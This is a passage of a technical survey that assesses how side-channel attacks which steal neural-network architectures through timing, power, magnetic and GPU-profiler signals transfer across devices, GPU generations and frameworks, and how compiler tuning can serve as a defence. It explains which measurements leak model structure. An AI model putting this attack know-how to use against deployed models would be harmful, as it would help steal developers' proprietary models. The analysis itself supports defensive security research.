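| GPU and CPU | 94.7% | 77.2% | 97.1% | 82.0% |

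In their introduction, Patwari and colleagues summarise their "platform portability" tests with two scores, 98.9% on seen variants and 86.6% on unseen ones. Both come from the Xavier NX, using the combination of measurements that did best there. The other six combinations scored between 65.2% and 79.8% on unseen variants. On the original Nano, the best combination for unseen variants was memory and CPU. An attacker who chose that combination for the NX because of the Nano result would have scored 77.4%, about nine points below the 86.6% in the introduction.

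A small candidate set makes transfer look easier than it is, even after allowing for chance. Suppose an attack uses only total runtime, and its five candidates take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 milliseconds. If a new device distorts each runtime by up to 30%, the attack still identifies all five correctly. If 90 candidates were instead spaced by a constant ratio over the same range, neighbouring runtimes would differ by only about 3%, and the same distortion would ruin the attack. The retained advantage would be 100% in the first experiment and close to zero in the second, even though both use the same pair of devices.

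Candidate sets can also leave out the networks that are hardest to tell apart. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of physical side-channel attacks on neural networks, note that attacks on architecture assume square convolution filters. They ran a 1 × 4 filter and a 2 × 2 filter on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, and the electromagnetic traces looked very similar. The timing differed slightly, but an attacker who had never recorded the 1 × 4 filter could easily mistake it for the 2 × 2 filter.

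The choice of score also matters for attacks that reconstruct a network layer by layer. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reads a processor's built-in energy meter 1,000 times a second while the processor runs the hidden network. The attack first assigns each reading to a type of layer and turns the result into a sequence of layers, then estimates details such as filter sizes in a second stage. The paper reports two scores for the first stage. Sample accuracy is the share of readings assigned to the right type of layer. Structure accuracy measures how close the recovered sequence is to the true one, based on the number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to make them match.

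Gao and colleagues also trained the earlier magnetic-sensor attack's method on their energy readings. It reached 89.88% sample accuracy but only 54.45% structure accuracy. The gap is wide because a few stray errors can add many false layers. If a convolution covers 100 readings and the attack labels one in the middle as pooling, 99% of the labels are right, but the attack reports three layers instead of one.

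Structure accuracy is also different from the share of networks that the attack recovers completely. If an attack identifies each layer correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets every layer of a 50-layer network right only about 61% of the time. Scores for the second stage can leave out failures in the first. For example, in their comparison with the magnetic-sensor method, Gao and colleagues passed only the readings with the correct layer type to the second stage.

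### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Papers use words such as "generalise", "portable" and "transferable" for three different findings. One is that the leak exists on several backends. Another is replication, in which the same method works after training on the new device. The strongest is transfer, in which an attack trained on one device works on another. A defender who hears that an attack "works on three GPUs" needs to know which of these the researchers tested, because replication still requires the attacker to obtain a matching device.

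#### The leak exists on several backends

*FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) uses timing to infer private facts about a person rather than a network's architecture. It targets a service that looks up a confidential record, such as a medical history, and feeds it into a network along with the user's query. The record affects how many zeros appear inside the network. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, so on those chips the response time depends on the record.

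The leak appeared with two kinds of processor instructions on Intel CPUs, AVX and AMX, and on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. In choosing among ten surgical procedures, the attack was 60.98% accurate on AVX, 61.06% on AMX and 70.30% on the A100. If the procedures were equally common, random guessing would be 10% accurate, so the average advantage on the A100 would be about 60 percentage points. The advantage of "up to 98.87 pp" in the abstract applies only to the easiest case.

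These results are good evidence that the problem affects more than one chip, and Intel and NVIDIA both confirmed the findings. But Asher and colleagues did not train the attack on AMX timings and test it on the A100. They didn't need to, because their attacker learns the timings by querying the target service itself.

*How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* (2020) reports a similar result for software. The attack monitors a CPU's cache to see which functions a framework calls, and it reveals the same information about a small test network under PyTorch and TensorFlow. However, the two frameworks use different libraries for matrix arithmetic. The attacker estimates layer sizes by timing candidates on hardware similar to the victim's.

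#### The method works after retraining

In their Jetson study, Patwari and colleagues define an attack as portable if "the original attack pipeline", meaning the whole procedure including training, is about as successful on the new platform as on the old one. For the NX and the TX2, they recorded all the networks again and trained new classifiers. These classifiers used 4.5 seconds of each recording instead of 8, because the two boards run the networks faster than the Nano. They write that the attacker has to know the target device and "build a new classifier targeting that device".

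Confusingly, they also call their attack "transferable", meaning that it can recognise unseen variants of a network family. This is useful, but it concerns transfer to new networks, not to new hardware.

Some of the Nano's classifiers could not have run on data from the NX, because the recordings contain different numbers of CPU measurements. The Nano has four CPU cores, while the NX has two active cores in its default mode. A classifier that used only memory would have avoided this problem, but Patwari and colleagues do not report testing one across boards. Their results suggest that it would have lost accuracy, because the shape of a network's memory use evidently changes from board to board, even when the attack works on both. On the Nano, the memory-only classifier mostly mistook unseen DenseNets for AlexNet or Inception, while on the NX it mistook them for ResNets.

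Motta (2026) is more explicit in a thesis about TEXAS, an attack that runs small spy programs on the victim's GPU. The attack worked on three NVIDIA cards, the RTX 3050, 4070 and 5070, and Motta describes this as generalisation "when retrained on data from the target device". It achieved a weighted F1 score above 0.90 at sorting programs into five broad categories, one of which is cryptocurrency mining. That is an easier task than identifying the exact network.

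The portability claim in Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2023), *AI Attacks AI*, is less well supported. They attacked NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA design for a chip that runs neural networks, through its power use and timing. Their abstract calls the solution "portable to other hardware neural networks", but they tested it on only one FPGA board. Some other chips come as USB sticks, which they expect to be easy to set up, and they expect the same signal processing to work on them.

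Much of the attack is specific to the design they tested. They chose electronic filters that suited that board's signals. Their version of NVDLA applies at most eight convolution filters at once, so a layer with 20 filters shows up in the power trace as three batches. On a chip that could apply 32 at once, the same layer would be a single batch. An attacker could no doubt learn the new patterns, but would have to record them first.

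Even on the original board, the published accuracies are for recovering individual properties of a network, not the whole network. Gupta and colleagues tested four properties of the first convolution and pooling layers of LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and scored between 95% and 100% on each. If the errors are independent, the attack gets all four right 94% of the time, and all eight properties of two such pairs of layers right 88% of the time.

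Horváth and colleagues conclude that current physical attacks are "highly platform dependent". Their survey covers 27 attacks that use power, electromagnetic or timing signals, and it lists a profiling device identical to the target among the attacker's standard capabilities. The conclusion is a judgement about how researchers design attacks, not a measurement of how much accuracy the attacks lose on other hardware. The same survey describes one technique for extracting weights, differential power analysis, as a general solution that works across platforms. Both claims can be true because a technique can work on many platforms even if each attack that uses it needs measurements from the platform it targets.

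#### The trained attack transfers

The "Generalization" section of DeepTheft tests a different side channel, not different hardware. Gao and colleagues retrained the attack on readings of the processor's clock frequency instead of energy readings. Structure accuracy was 99.04%, against 99.75% with energy readings, which shows that their learning method can handle another signal. They used the same machine throughout, with an Intel Xeon W-2123, both to profile known networks and as the victim.

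They also recorded the energy use of one network on a rented Amazon server and found that the trace looked like the one from their own machine. From this they infer that DeepTheft could steal a model from such a server. The similarity is some evidence for this, but they did not run the trained attack on the server's trace, and small differences can greatly affect a classifier's output.

The real transfer test is in a short paragraph of the discussion. Gao and colleagues applied the attack they had trained on the Xeon, without retraining, to recordings from a laptop processor, the Intel i7-4710MQ. Sample accuracy fell from 99.26% to 79.79%, and structure accuracy from 99.75% to 59.83%. The paragraph doesn't specify the software on the laptop or the number of networks in the test, so the processor may not account for the whole drop.

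It also gives no chance level, which makes the loss hard to judge. If chance were zero, the attack would have retained 80% of its advantage in sample accuracy. But in one of its recordings, a single convolutional layer takes up more than half of the readings, so an attacker could do fairly well by labelling everything as convolution. If that strategy scored 50% overall, the retained advantage would be only 60%. The structure score has a similar problem, because a typical sequence of layers, guessed without looking at the recording, would partly match many networks.

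## What happens to accuracy when the device changes

The smallest hardware change an attacker can face is from one unit of a product to another. Won, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Time to Leak* (2021) on the Intel Compute Stick 2, a USB stick with a chip for running neural networks. They timed nine networks from the VGG and ResNet families on one stick, then tried to identify the same networks on two other sticks. A single timing gave the right answer 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. If the attack was always right on the original stick, it kept at least about 97% of its advantage over random guessing on the other two.

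The attack uses a density estimate to match timings to networks. A network's runtime varies slightly between runs, so the attacker times each known network repeatedly and smooths the results into a curve that is highest at the most common runtimes. The attacker then times the hidden network once and checks which known network's curve is highest at that runtime.

Suppose two networks average 50 and 51 milliseconds on the attacker's stick, and each network's times follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds. At 50.3 milliseconds, the first curve is about 150 times as high as the second, so the attacker can be confident that the network is the first one. But if the victim's stick is 1% slower, the first network will average 50.5 milliseconds on it, halfway between the two curves, and the attacker can only guess. Averaging many timings would not help, because it removes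 random noise but not a constant difference between two devices.

The high success rate therefore means that the three sticks differed in speed by much less than the networks differed in runtime. The sticks may not have needed to be very similar, because VGG and ResNet networks come in a few standard depths, from 11 layers to 152. If the two closest networks differed by 10%, the sticks could differ by almost 5% without causing errors. A larger set of candidate networks would reduce this tolerance. Three sticks are also too few to show how much the product varies between production batches.

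Still, the result does show transfer under a realistic threat. As Won and colleagues point out, the attacker can build the profiles on a device they legally own and then query the victim's device once.

### Why power attacks transfer less well between identical chips

Researchers who attack encryption chips have studied differences between devices for longer, mostly with power and electromagnetic measurements. Their results are less favourable to the attacker. *Mind the Portability* (Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack on the encryption in a wireless keyboard that succeeded every time on the keyboard used for profiling, but only 28% of the time on a different one.

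Bhasin and colleagues attacked AES-128, a standard cipher. The attack recovers the key one small part at a time, ranking the possible values of each part by how well they explain the power traces. More traces usually improve the ranking. When both the key and the device changed, the best attack needed more than 20 times as many traces as it did when both stayed the same. The change of device may account for only part of that increase, since the key changed too.

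The usual way of tuning an attack makes the problem worse. Researchers tend to choose a classifier's settings by testing it on spare traces from the profiling device, which favors settings that fit that device's peculiarities. Bhasin and colleagues propose a procedure that accounts for variation between devices during profiling. It improved the attack by about a factor of ten, which they say completely offset the loss.

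Wang, Ninan and colleagues (2023) cite five other studies in which hardware differences between the training and target devices increased the number of traces needed or could prevent the attacker from recovering the key at all. But the evidence is mixed. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* describes one study in which an attack on a certified security chip carried over well to a second device, and another in which researchers had to adapt their classifier because even identical iPhones differed.

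The same paper reports an experiment by two laboratories, in Munich and Zurich. One laboratory initially used an STM32F3 microcontroller whose part number differed from the other's by only two characters, and the team confirmed that the two variants behave differently. After they had matched the chips, the Zurich team still had to set its oscilloscope to twice the voltage range used in Munich. Even so, an attack trained on one laboratory's recordings worked on the other's. The training data came from many probe positions, so the attack did not depend on placing the probe in exactly the same spot.

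#### Why execution time may be steadier

*Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), a study of eavesdropping through phone cameras, explains that every trace combines the signal with the physical response of the particular device. In a power measurement, small manufacturing differences change how much current a chip draws for the same computation, and the circuit board, probe and amplifier also affect the reading.

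Fewer such factors affect execution time. On a simple chip, it equals the number of clock cycles divided by the clock rate. The program largely determines the number of cycles, and a quartz crystal typically keeps the clock rate within about 0.01% of its nominal value. Two chips running the same program can therefore draw noticeably different amounts of current and still take almost the same time. This may be why Won and colleagues' attack carried over so well, although they did not compare timing with power on the same sticks.

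The argument is weaker for GPUs. Their clock rates vary, so even two cards of the same model can run at different speeds. Timings taken over a USB cable or a network also include delays outside the chip.

Timing also has a disadvantage, which is that more measurements may not make up for a poor profile. They often do for an attacker trying to recover a key, because each new input provides fresh evidence about the same key. But if one network takes as long on a different GPU as another did on the profiling device, the attacker will mistake the first network for the second no matter how many timings they collect.

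### A magnetic sensor on six graphics cards

The magnetic-sensor attack in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* relies on both power and time. A GPU must finish one step of a network, such as a convolution, before it starts the next, so its power draw drops briefly between steps. The sensor takes 47,000 readings per second, and a classifier labels each one with a type of step. A second set of classifiers then estimates details such as filter size from the signal's strength and each step's duration.

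The paper first tests transfer between two GTX 1080 cards, in machines with different processors and memory. A classifier trained on one card correctly labelled 94.5% of the readings from the other. The paper describes this as very close to the result for a single card, but the single-card figure it reports in detail, 96.8%, is for a Titan V. The comparison therefore suggests that little accuracy was lost but doesn't measure how much.

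Convolutions accounted for 51% of the readings in the GTX 1080 test, so an attacker could have scored 51% by labelling every reading as convolution. The classifier was much less reliable on small steps, recognising only 38% of the readings from the activation function tanh, for example. Part of this weakness is unrelated to transfer, since the figure on the Titan V was only 56%.

In a harder test, the researchers used six cards running the same versions of the operating system, CUDA and framework. They trained the classifier on five cards and tested it on the sixth, then repeated the test with all six cards in the training data. The last column below shows the estimated retained advantage, using 51% as the chance level and the all-six score in place of same-device accuracy.

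| Target card | Trained on the other five | Trained on all six | Estimated retained advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 960 | 61.3% | 96.5% | 23% |
| MSI 1060 | 77.4% | 88.6% | 71% |
| MSI 1070 | 83.4% | 93.4% | 77% |
| MSI 1080 | 87.1% | 91.7% | 89% |
| EVGA 1080 | 93.2% | 95.8% | 94% |
| GTX 1080 | 93.9% | 95.2% | 97% |

Three of the six cards are 1080s, and they have the three best results. When one is the target, the other two are still in the training data, so these results are closer to the twin test than to a test on unfamiliar hardware. The 1070 uses the same chip as the 1080 with fewer processors enabled, and the 1060 uses a smaller chip of the same generation. The GTX 960 is the only card from an earlier generation, and it has by far the worst result.

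The GTX 960's signal differs from those of the newer cards, so the classifier needed examples of it. The signal is not especially hard to read, since the GTX 960's score was the highest of the six when the training data included that card.

The estimate of 23% may even be generous, because the six-card test could have had a different mix of steps from the twin test. In the Titan V test, convolutions made up 75% of the readings. If the proportion was that high for the GTX 960, its 61.3% accuracy would be worse than labelling every reading as convolution.

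These scores also measure accuracy on individual readings, not whole networks. On the Titan V, where the classifier labelled 96.8% of readings correctly, the attack recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. At 61% or 77% accuracy, it would probably recover far fewer.

The later stage, which estimates the size of each layer, might transfer even worse because it uses each step's duration. A convolution that takes 2 milliseconds on a GTX 1080 takes longer on the slower GTX 960, so the classifier could mistake it for a larger convolution. The paper states that a good reconstruction requires training data from similar hardware.

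### InferNet on two GPUs

The InferNet attack, which identifies a network from its kernels and their runtimes, provides a more direct test on GPUs. Each profile gives totals and averages over ten inferences on an input of zeros, but not the order in which the kernels ran. Anwar and colleagues argue that such totals are more stable than a detailed trace because they average out changes in scheduling and clock speed. However, averaging cannot remove a lasting difference between two cards.

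The attack requires unusual access to the target, because the attacker must be able to run nvprof, NVIDIA's older profiling tool, without administrator rights. NVIDIA later added a setting that restricts profiling to administrators, but Anwar and colleagues argue that some cloud platforms don't enforce it and that old versions of the software may still work.

In *EZClone*, an earlier version of the same work, Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2023) call the need for administrator rights the tool's biggest drawback. They point out that an attacker would have those rights if the developer distributed the model as a program for customers to run on their own machines. But such an attacker could also choose the GPU, so would not need the attack to transfer.

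#### The results

Anwar and colleagues tested transfer between a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000, giving each classifier 25 kernel measurements as input. They trained the classifiers on profiles of 56 image networks from one GPU and tested them on profiles of the same architectures from the other. The networks in the training data sort images into 1,000 categories, while those in the test data use only 10, so their final layers differ. This difference does little harm by itself, since five of the seven classifiers still identified every network correctly when the training and test profiles came from the same GPU.

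| Classifier | Same GPU | RTX 8000 to T4 | T4 to RTX 8000 | Family, RTX 8000 to T4 | Family, T4 to RTX 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Random forest | 100% | 42.5% | 45.3% | 81.4% | 59.7% |
| Nearest centroid | 100% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 76.3% | 50.5% |
| K nearest neighbours | 100% | 35.2% | 28.1% | 74.1% | 51.2% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 34.1% | 28.5% | 78.5% | 48.1% |
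| Neural network | 95.2% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 32.5% | 31.1% |
| AdaBoost | 35.4% | 6.2% | 34.1% | 26.1% | 65.2% |

Chance accuracy is 1 in 56, or 1.8%. Naive Bayes, which weighs each measurement separately, retained 71% of its advantage over chance in one direction and 74% in the other. The random forest retained 41% and 44%, and the other three classifiers with perfect same-GPU scores retained between 27% and 34%. AdaBoost retained 96% from the T4 to the RTX 8000, but only because its accuracy on the original GPU was already poor.

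Family accuracy held up better. EfficientNet is the largest family in the test, with 11 of the 56 networks, so an attacker who always guessed it would be right 20% of the time. Naive Bayes kept about 95% of its advantage over that baseline in both directions. The random forest kept 77% from the RTX 8000 to the T4 but only 50% from the T4 to the RTX 8000.

Identifying only the family can still be useful, because an attacker who knows that the hidden network is one of nine ResNet variants has far fewer possibilities to test by other means. Weiss and colleagues add that family accuracy would become top-1 accuracy if each family had only one candidate. This is roughly right, but such an attack would only distinguish ResNets from VGGs, not ResNet-50 from ResNet-101.

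#### Why accuracy fell between such similar cards

At the clock speeds recorded while running GoogLeNet, the RTX 8000 could do about 4.4 times as much arithmetic per second as the T4, although their data sheets imply that nearly every operator should run about twice as fast. The RTX 8000 averaged 1,378 MHz in the 2023 study, the T4 averaged 563 MHz in the 2026 study, and the RTX 8000 has 1.8 times as many arithmetic cores. Idle time in the averages probably doesn't explain the difference, because the highest readings, 1,395 and 585 MHz, give almost the same ratio.

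Both cards ran their memory close to full speed, so the bandwidth ratio stayed at about 2. A compute-bound operator could therefore run 4.4 times as fast, but a memory-bound one only about twice as fast, which would change the ratio of their runtimes by a factor of about two.

The GoogLeNet profiles also show uneven speed-ups. One Winograd convolution kernel, called 190 times in each profile, ran 2.5 times as fast on the RTX 8000 as on the T4, averaging 29 microseconds instead of 73. Copying data to the GPU was slower on the RTX 8000, taking 4.9 milliseconds instead of 3.9. The choice of kernels also differed. The Winograd kernel took 32% of the time on the T4, more than any other item listed, but 19% on the RTX 8000, where another convolution kernel took 44%.

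Some of these differences may come from software, because the two studies used different versions of PyTorch. The transfer test has the same problem, since in the 2023 version the RTX 8000 ran CUDA 10.2 and the T4 ran CUDA 11.2. All 25 chosen kernel measurements were available on both machines, so the attack did not fail for lack of data. But neither study can separate the effect of the card from that of its software.

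#### How much of the transfer depends on timing

InferNet's results may overstate how well runtimes alone would transfer. When Anwar and colleagues gave the classifiers only a list of the kernels and events in a profile, with no times or counts, six of the seven still identified 52% to 57% of networks on a single GPU. The T4 and the RTX 8000 use largely the same kernels, so this information should often carry over from one to the other.

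The number of times a network calls a kernel also doesn't depend on the card's speed, and Anwar and colleagues rank one such count among their top five measurements. Naive Bayes may have transferred best because it made better use of counts like this, though neither paper tests that explanation. An attacker who can only time a web service can't see kernel names or call counts, so InferNet's 71% to 75% is not a good estimate of how often such an attacker would succeed on a different card.

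### Is InferNet "hardware-agnostic"?

Anwar and colleagues conclude that a GPU profile is a "hardware-agnostic side-channel within an architectural generation", and their introduction reports 75% accuracy across GPUs. The restriction to one generation is important because both cards belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation, so the experiment provides no evidence about other generations. The attack depends on the hardware even within Turing, since a random forest that made no errors on one card misidentified more than half of the networks on the other.

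The 75% is the best of 14 results, from seven classifiers tested in two directions. An attacker would have had no reason to choose naive Bayes in advance, since five classifiers were perfect on the profiling card. Those five averaged 44% accuracy on the T4 and 41% on the RTX 8000. Anwar and colleagues call the random forest the best classifier overall, and an attacker who used it would have scored 42.5% or 45.3%, depending on the direction.

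Feature selection may also have raised accuracy. In the 2023 version, Weiss and colleagues chose the 25 measurements using profiles from the RTX 8000. An attacker who trains on the RTX 8000 and attacks a T4 could do the same, but one who trains on a T4 and attacks the RTX 8000 would not have the RTX 8000's profiles when choosing measurements. The highest figure in the 2023 study, 75.0%, comes from attacking the RTX 8000, so the 72.2% from attacking the T4 is a fairer measure.

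Some of the 2026 figures can't be right as they stand. Top-5 accuracy is the share of cases in which the true network is among the classifier's five best guesses. Those cases include every one in which the first guess was right, so top-5 accuracy can't be lower than top-1 accuracy on the same predictions. But for transfer from the T4 to the RTX 8000, naive Bayes has a top-1 accuracy of 74.6% and a top-5 accuracy of 74.1%. For K nearest neighbours, the figures are 28.1% and 26.8%. The differences are small and might come from combining separate runs, but one of them affects the headline result.

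The 2023 study has no such inconsistency. Its cross-GPU results are nevertheless strikingly close to the later ones:

| Classifier | RTX 8000 to T4, 2023 | RTX 8000 to T4, 2026 | T4 to RTX 8000, 2023 | T4 to RTX 8000, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 72.2% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| Random forest | 41.7% | 42.5% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| Logistic regression | 33.3% | 34.1% | 27.8% | 28.5% |

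All seven classifiers scored within one percentage point of their 2023 results in both directions, although the number of candidate networks had risen from 36 to 56. Adding 20 networks would normally change some scores by more than that. The 2026 results are therefore weak independent confirmation of the earlier ones.

The 2023 figures are also less precise than they look. Every top-1 score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each architecture was counted as either right or wrong. Naive Bayes identified 26 of 36 networks in one direction and 27 in the other. If those 36 were a random sample of networks, a score of 26 would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 56% to 84%.

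The basic finding still holds. Correctly naming 26 of 36 architectures is far better than chance, and even the weaker classifiers usually did much better than guessing. A defender whose card is of the same generation as the attacker's should assume that an attacker who can obtain a kernel profile can often identify the network's family and sometimes the exact network.

### Across generations and vendors

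No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a timing attack on one generation of GPU and tested it, unaltered, on another. Tests between vendors, such as from NVIDIA to AMD, also appear to be missing.

The TEXAS study used three cards from successive NVIDIA generations, but Motta retrained the classifier for each one, so the study did not test whether a classifier trained on one card works on another. Even with retraining, the F1 score for identifying specific models ranged from 0.63 for similar networks to 0.96 for distinctive ones. One of the attack's two spy programs times a method of copying data that NVIDIA introduced with the Ampere generation, so it would not work on the older T4 or RTX 8000.

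The closest evidence comes from two attacks that use power or energy readings as well as time, so a pure timing attack could do better or worse. On GPUs, a classifier trained on newer cards labelled 61.3% of the readings from a GTX 960 correctly. On CPUs, DeepTheft's structure accuracy fell to about 60% on a laptop processor. Both attacks lost much more accuracy than the attacks between two units of the same device model.

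InferNet would probably be less accurate on a newer generation of GPUs. Two of its three most informative measurements are the total and average times of a matrix-multiplication kernel called `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`. Newer NVIDIA GPUs usually run other kernels for the same work, often with names that begin with "ampere". If a kernel is missing from a profile, InferNet substitutes that kernel's average across the dataset, which doesn't help identify the network. An attacker could try to match the old kernels to the new ones by hand, but the new kernels may divide the work differently.

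This kind of attack would be even harder to transfer from NVIDIA to AMD, because AMD's GPUs use different kernel libraries and don't support nvprof. An attack based only on total runtime could still be attempted, since runtime can be measured on any vendor's hardware, but how often it would identify the right network there is unknown.

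## What happens when the framework or compiler changes

In the InferNet tests, the T4 and the RTX 8000 ran different software, so the difference in GPU may not explain all of the lost accuracy. Software alone can change a network's runtime profile, so an attacker who has the same GPU as the target but a different framework may do no better than one who has a different GPU.

### How software turns a network into kernels

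*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) describes three steps that turn a programmer's code into GPU kernels. A framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow first turns the code into a graph of operators. An optimiser then simplifies the graph, for example by calculating in advance anything that doesn't depend on the input. Finally, a scheduler decides how the chip will run each remaining operator.

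Frameworks usually take their kernels from shared libraries such as cuDNN. A developer can instead pass a network's graph to a deep learning compiler such as TVM, which generates kernels for that network. Slides from a 2024 talk at the security conference Black Hat describe the result as a standalone program that uses no libraries at runtime.

One of the compiler's main optimisations is operator fusion, which merges several operators into one kernel. In ResNet-18, batch normalisation follows each convolution and often precedes a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If these three run as separate kernels, each writes its output to memory and the next reads it back. A fused kernel normalises each value and applies the ReLU before writing the result to memory.

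A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 channels in ResNet-18 outputs a 56 × 56 grid for each channel, or about 0.8 MB in total at four bytes per value.

| | Three separate kernels | One fused kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the profile | Convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU | Convolution |
| Reading and writing of results | 4.0 MB | 0.8 MB |
| Relative running time | 114–115 | 100 |

The running times come from Li and colleagues, who switched fusion off for single convolutions of several sizes. The memory figures are a simple count that ignores the GPU's cache, which would absorb some of that traffic. Both columns describe the same mathematics, but with fusion two of the three entries no longer appear in the profile, and the remaining kernel does more work than a plain convolution.

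Fusion speeds up some networks more than others. Suppose two networks each spend 20 microseconds on batch normalisation and ReLU, and fusion removes almost all of that time. If convolutions take 20 microseconds in the first network and 200 in the second, the first becomes nearly twice as fast and the second only about 10% faster. As with a change of chip, no single conversion factor corrects the timings of every network.

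The scheduler introduces further differences because a convolution can be cut into tiles in many ways. TVM's AutoTVM tool tries different schedules on the target chip, using a statistical model to choose which to try next, and keeps the fastest. A tile size that suits a T4 may leave much of an H100 idle, so the same compiler can produce different kernels for the two chips.

The schedule also matters on a single chip. For one convolution, AutoTVM divided a dimension of 128 into 4 × 8 × 4. Li and colleagues changed this to 1 × 8 × 16 and adjusted the other dimension similarly. The running time and cache use changed noticeably, although the operator, compiler and GPU were the same. Another of their schedules performed poorly, with sharply higher running time and memory reads.

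### Moving between PyTorch and TensorFlow

Anwar and colleagues tested InferNet on 24 image networks run in both PyTorch and TensorFlow. They trained the seven classifiers on profiles from one framework and tested them on profiles from the other. The two frameworks used mostly different kernels, whereas the T4 and the RTX 8000 had used mostly the same ones.

| Classifier | PyTorch to TensorFlow | TensorFlow to PyTorch | Family, PyTorch to TensorFlow | Family, TensorFlow to PyTorch |
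|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 58.2% | 64.1% | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Random forest | 51.6% | 41.1% | 91.0% | 66.9% |
| K nearest neighbours | 43.5% | 36.7% | 82.7% | 59.9% |
| Nearest centroid | 32.8% | 26.8% | 70.1% | 48.9% |
| Logistic regression | 26.1% | 20.8% | 67.4% | 41.3% |
| AdaBoost | 14.1% | 17.9% | 32.6% | 51.7% |
| Neural network | 9.3% | 11.2% | 27.6% | 29.4% |

Random guessing among 24 networks would be right 4.2% of the time. If naive Bayes was perfect within a single framework, as it was on a single GPU, it kept 56% of its advantage over chance when moved between frameworks in one direction and 63% in the other. Between the two GPUs, where it had to choose among 56 networks, it kept 71% and 74%. Changing the framework therefore hurt naive Bayes, the best classifier, more than changing the GPU did.

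The comparison is only approximate. The PyTorch profiles came from the T4, but Anwar and colleagues don't specify which GPU ran the TensorFlow networks. InceptionResNetV2, one of the 24 TensorFlow networks, also seems to be missing from the PyTorch set. If so, an attack trained on PyTorch could not have identified it, and the highest possible score was 96%.

Family accuracy also looks better than it is, because eight of the 24 networks are EfficientNets and an attacker could score 33% by always guessing that family. Logistic regression's 41.3% is only slightly better. The random forest's 91.0% is well above that baseline, although the same classifier reached only 66.9% in the other direction.

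The attack probably worked despite such different kernels partly because both frameworks use NVIDIA's libraries for much of their heavy arithmetic. TensorFlow could therefore also call the NVIDIA matrix-multiplication kernel whose running times InferNet relies on most. But InferNet also counts calls to an elementwise kernel that, judging by its name, belongs to PyTorch and so would not appear in a TensorFlow profile.

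#### Training on both frameworks

When Anwar and colleagues trained the classifiers on profiles from both frameworks, naive Bayes and the random forest identified every network, and k nearest neighbours reached 96.5%. They conclude that training on both removes the dependence on a specific framework.

This result is useful to an attacker, but it isn't transfer, because the attacker has already recorded the networks in whichever framework the victim uses. The classifier only has to recognise profiles like those it has seen. The test shows that one classifier can learn two backends at once, but not how well it would do on a third.

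Anwar and colleagues expect attackers to need this extra profiling only once, because a new framework is unlikely to displace PyTorch and TensorFlow. But each framework comes in many versions, and developers can compile networks from either one with tools such as TVM. An attacker who has profiled ordinary PyTorch and TensorFlow may not have seen the kernels TVM would generate for the same network.

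#### An attack that fails completely

Attacks that reconstruct a network layer by layer may be more fragile. In *PINCH*, Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues (2022) tested one such attack, DeepSniffer, which predicts the sequence of layers from each kernel's running time and memory traffic. They scored it by fidelity, which is 1 if the predicted architecture matches the real one.

| Network | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
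|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.64 | −28.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.57 | −6.96 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.41 | −3.76 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.13 | −10.56 |

The negative scores make sense if fidelity is 1 minus the number of errors per layer. The prediction for VGG-16 would then have almost 30 errors per real layer. Hackett and colleagues found that TensorFlow made kernel calls that PyTorch did not, which led DeepSniffer to predict far too many layers. InferNet can ignore a kernel it has never seen, but an attack that converts a sequence of kernels into a sequence of layers has to handle every extra call.

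Changing the GPU seems to have hurt DeepSniffer far less than switching to TensorFlow did. Under PyTorch, its best score on each of three NVIDIA cards from different generations was between 0.71 and 0.78, although individual networks varied considerably. Hackett and colleagues don't say which card supplied the training data, so this isn't a clean test of transfer.

Even a new version of the same framework can remove a signal. Hackett and colleagues also tested DeepRecon, which monitors a CPU's cache for eight TensorFlow functions. Monitoring the matrix multiplication function did not work with TensorFlow 2.10. Accuracy was generally lower than with version 1.10 on three of the four processors, but unexpectedly high on the fourth. The newer test also included more networks, so the lost signal may not explain the whole difference.

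### Why pruning made little difference

Pruning removes the less important weights from a network. Anwar and colleagues pruned half the weights from 56 image networks, then tested classifiers they had trained on the unpruned versions. Naive Bayes and the random forest still identified every network, and all the other classifiers except AdaBoost and the neural network classifier scored at least 94%.

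Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero without changing the size of any layer. Ordinary GPU kernels multiply by the zeros anyway, so the kernels and their running times should hardly change.

Anwar and colleagues describe InferNet as effective even after "extensive optimizations", but that claim is too broad. Harder tests would be structured pruning, which shrinks layers by removing whole channels, or a compiler that replaces the kernels.

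### Compilation as a defence

If attacks depend so heavily on software, a defender could change the software on purpose. *Compilation as a Defense* (Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this with AutoTVM. The attacker in the paper can record how each kernel reads and writes the GPU's cache while the victim's network runs, and uses DeepSniffer to interpret the recordings.

In a test on four networks compiled for an A100 GPU, AutoTVM tried up to 500 schedules. With this tuning, DeepSniffer's fidelity fell 40% for DenseNet-121, from 0.168 to 0.101, and 43% for the object detector YOLOv4, from 0.222 to 0.126. DeepSniffer failed on the language model RoBERTa with or without tuning because it did not recognize the operators.

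The headline 43% drop is less than 0.1 in absolute terms, because the attack's score was already low. In the PINCH study, DeepSniffer scored 0.78 on DenseNet-161, a larger network from the same family, in PyTorch on a GTX 1080. Most of the loss may therefore have come before any tuning, from the switch to TVM, the newer GPU or the different profiling tool, though the experiment can't separate these causes.

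One advantage of the defence is that a tuned network runs faster. Its main drawback is the search for good schedules, which took 83 GPU-hours across all the networks and settings.

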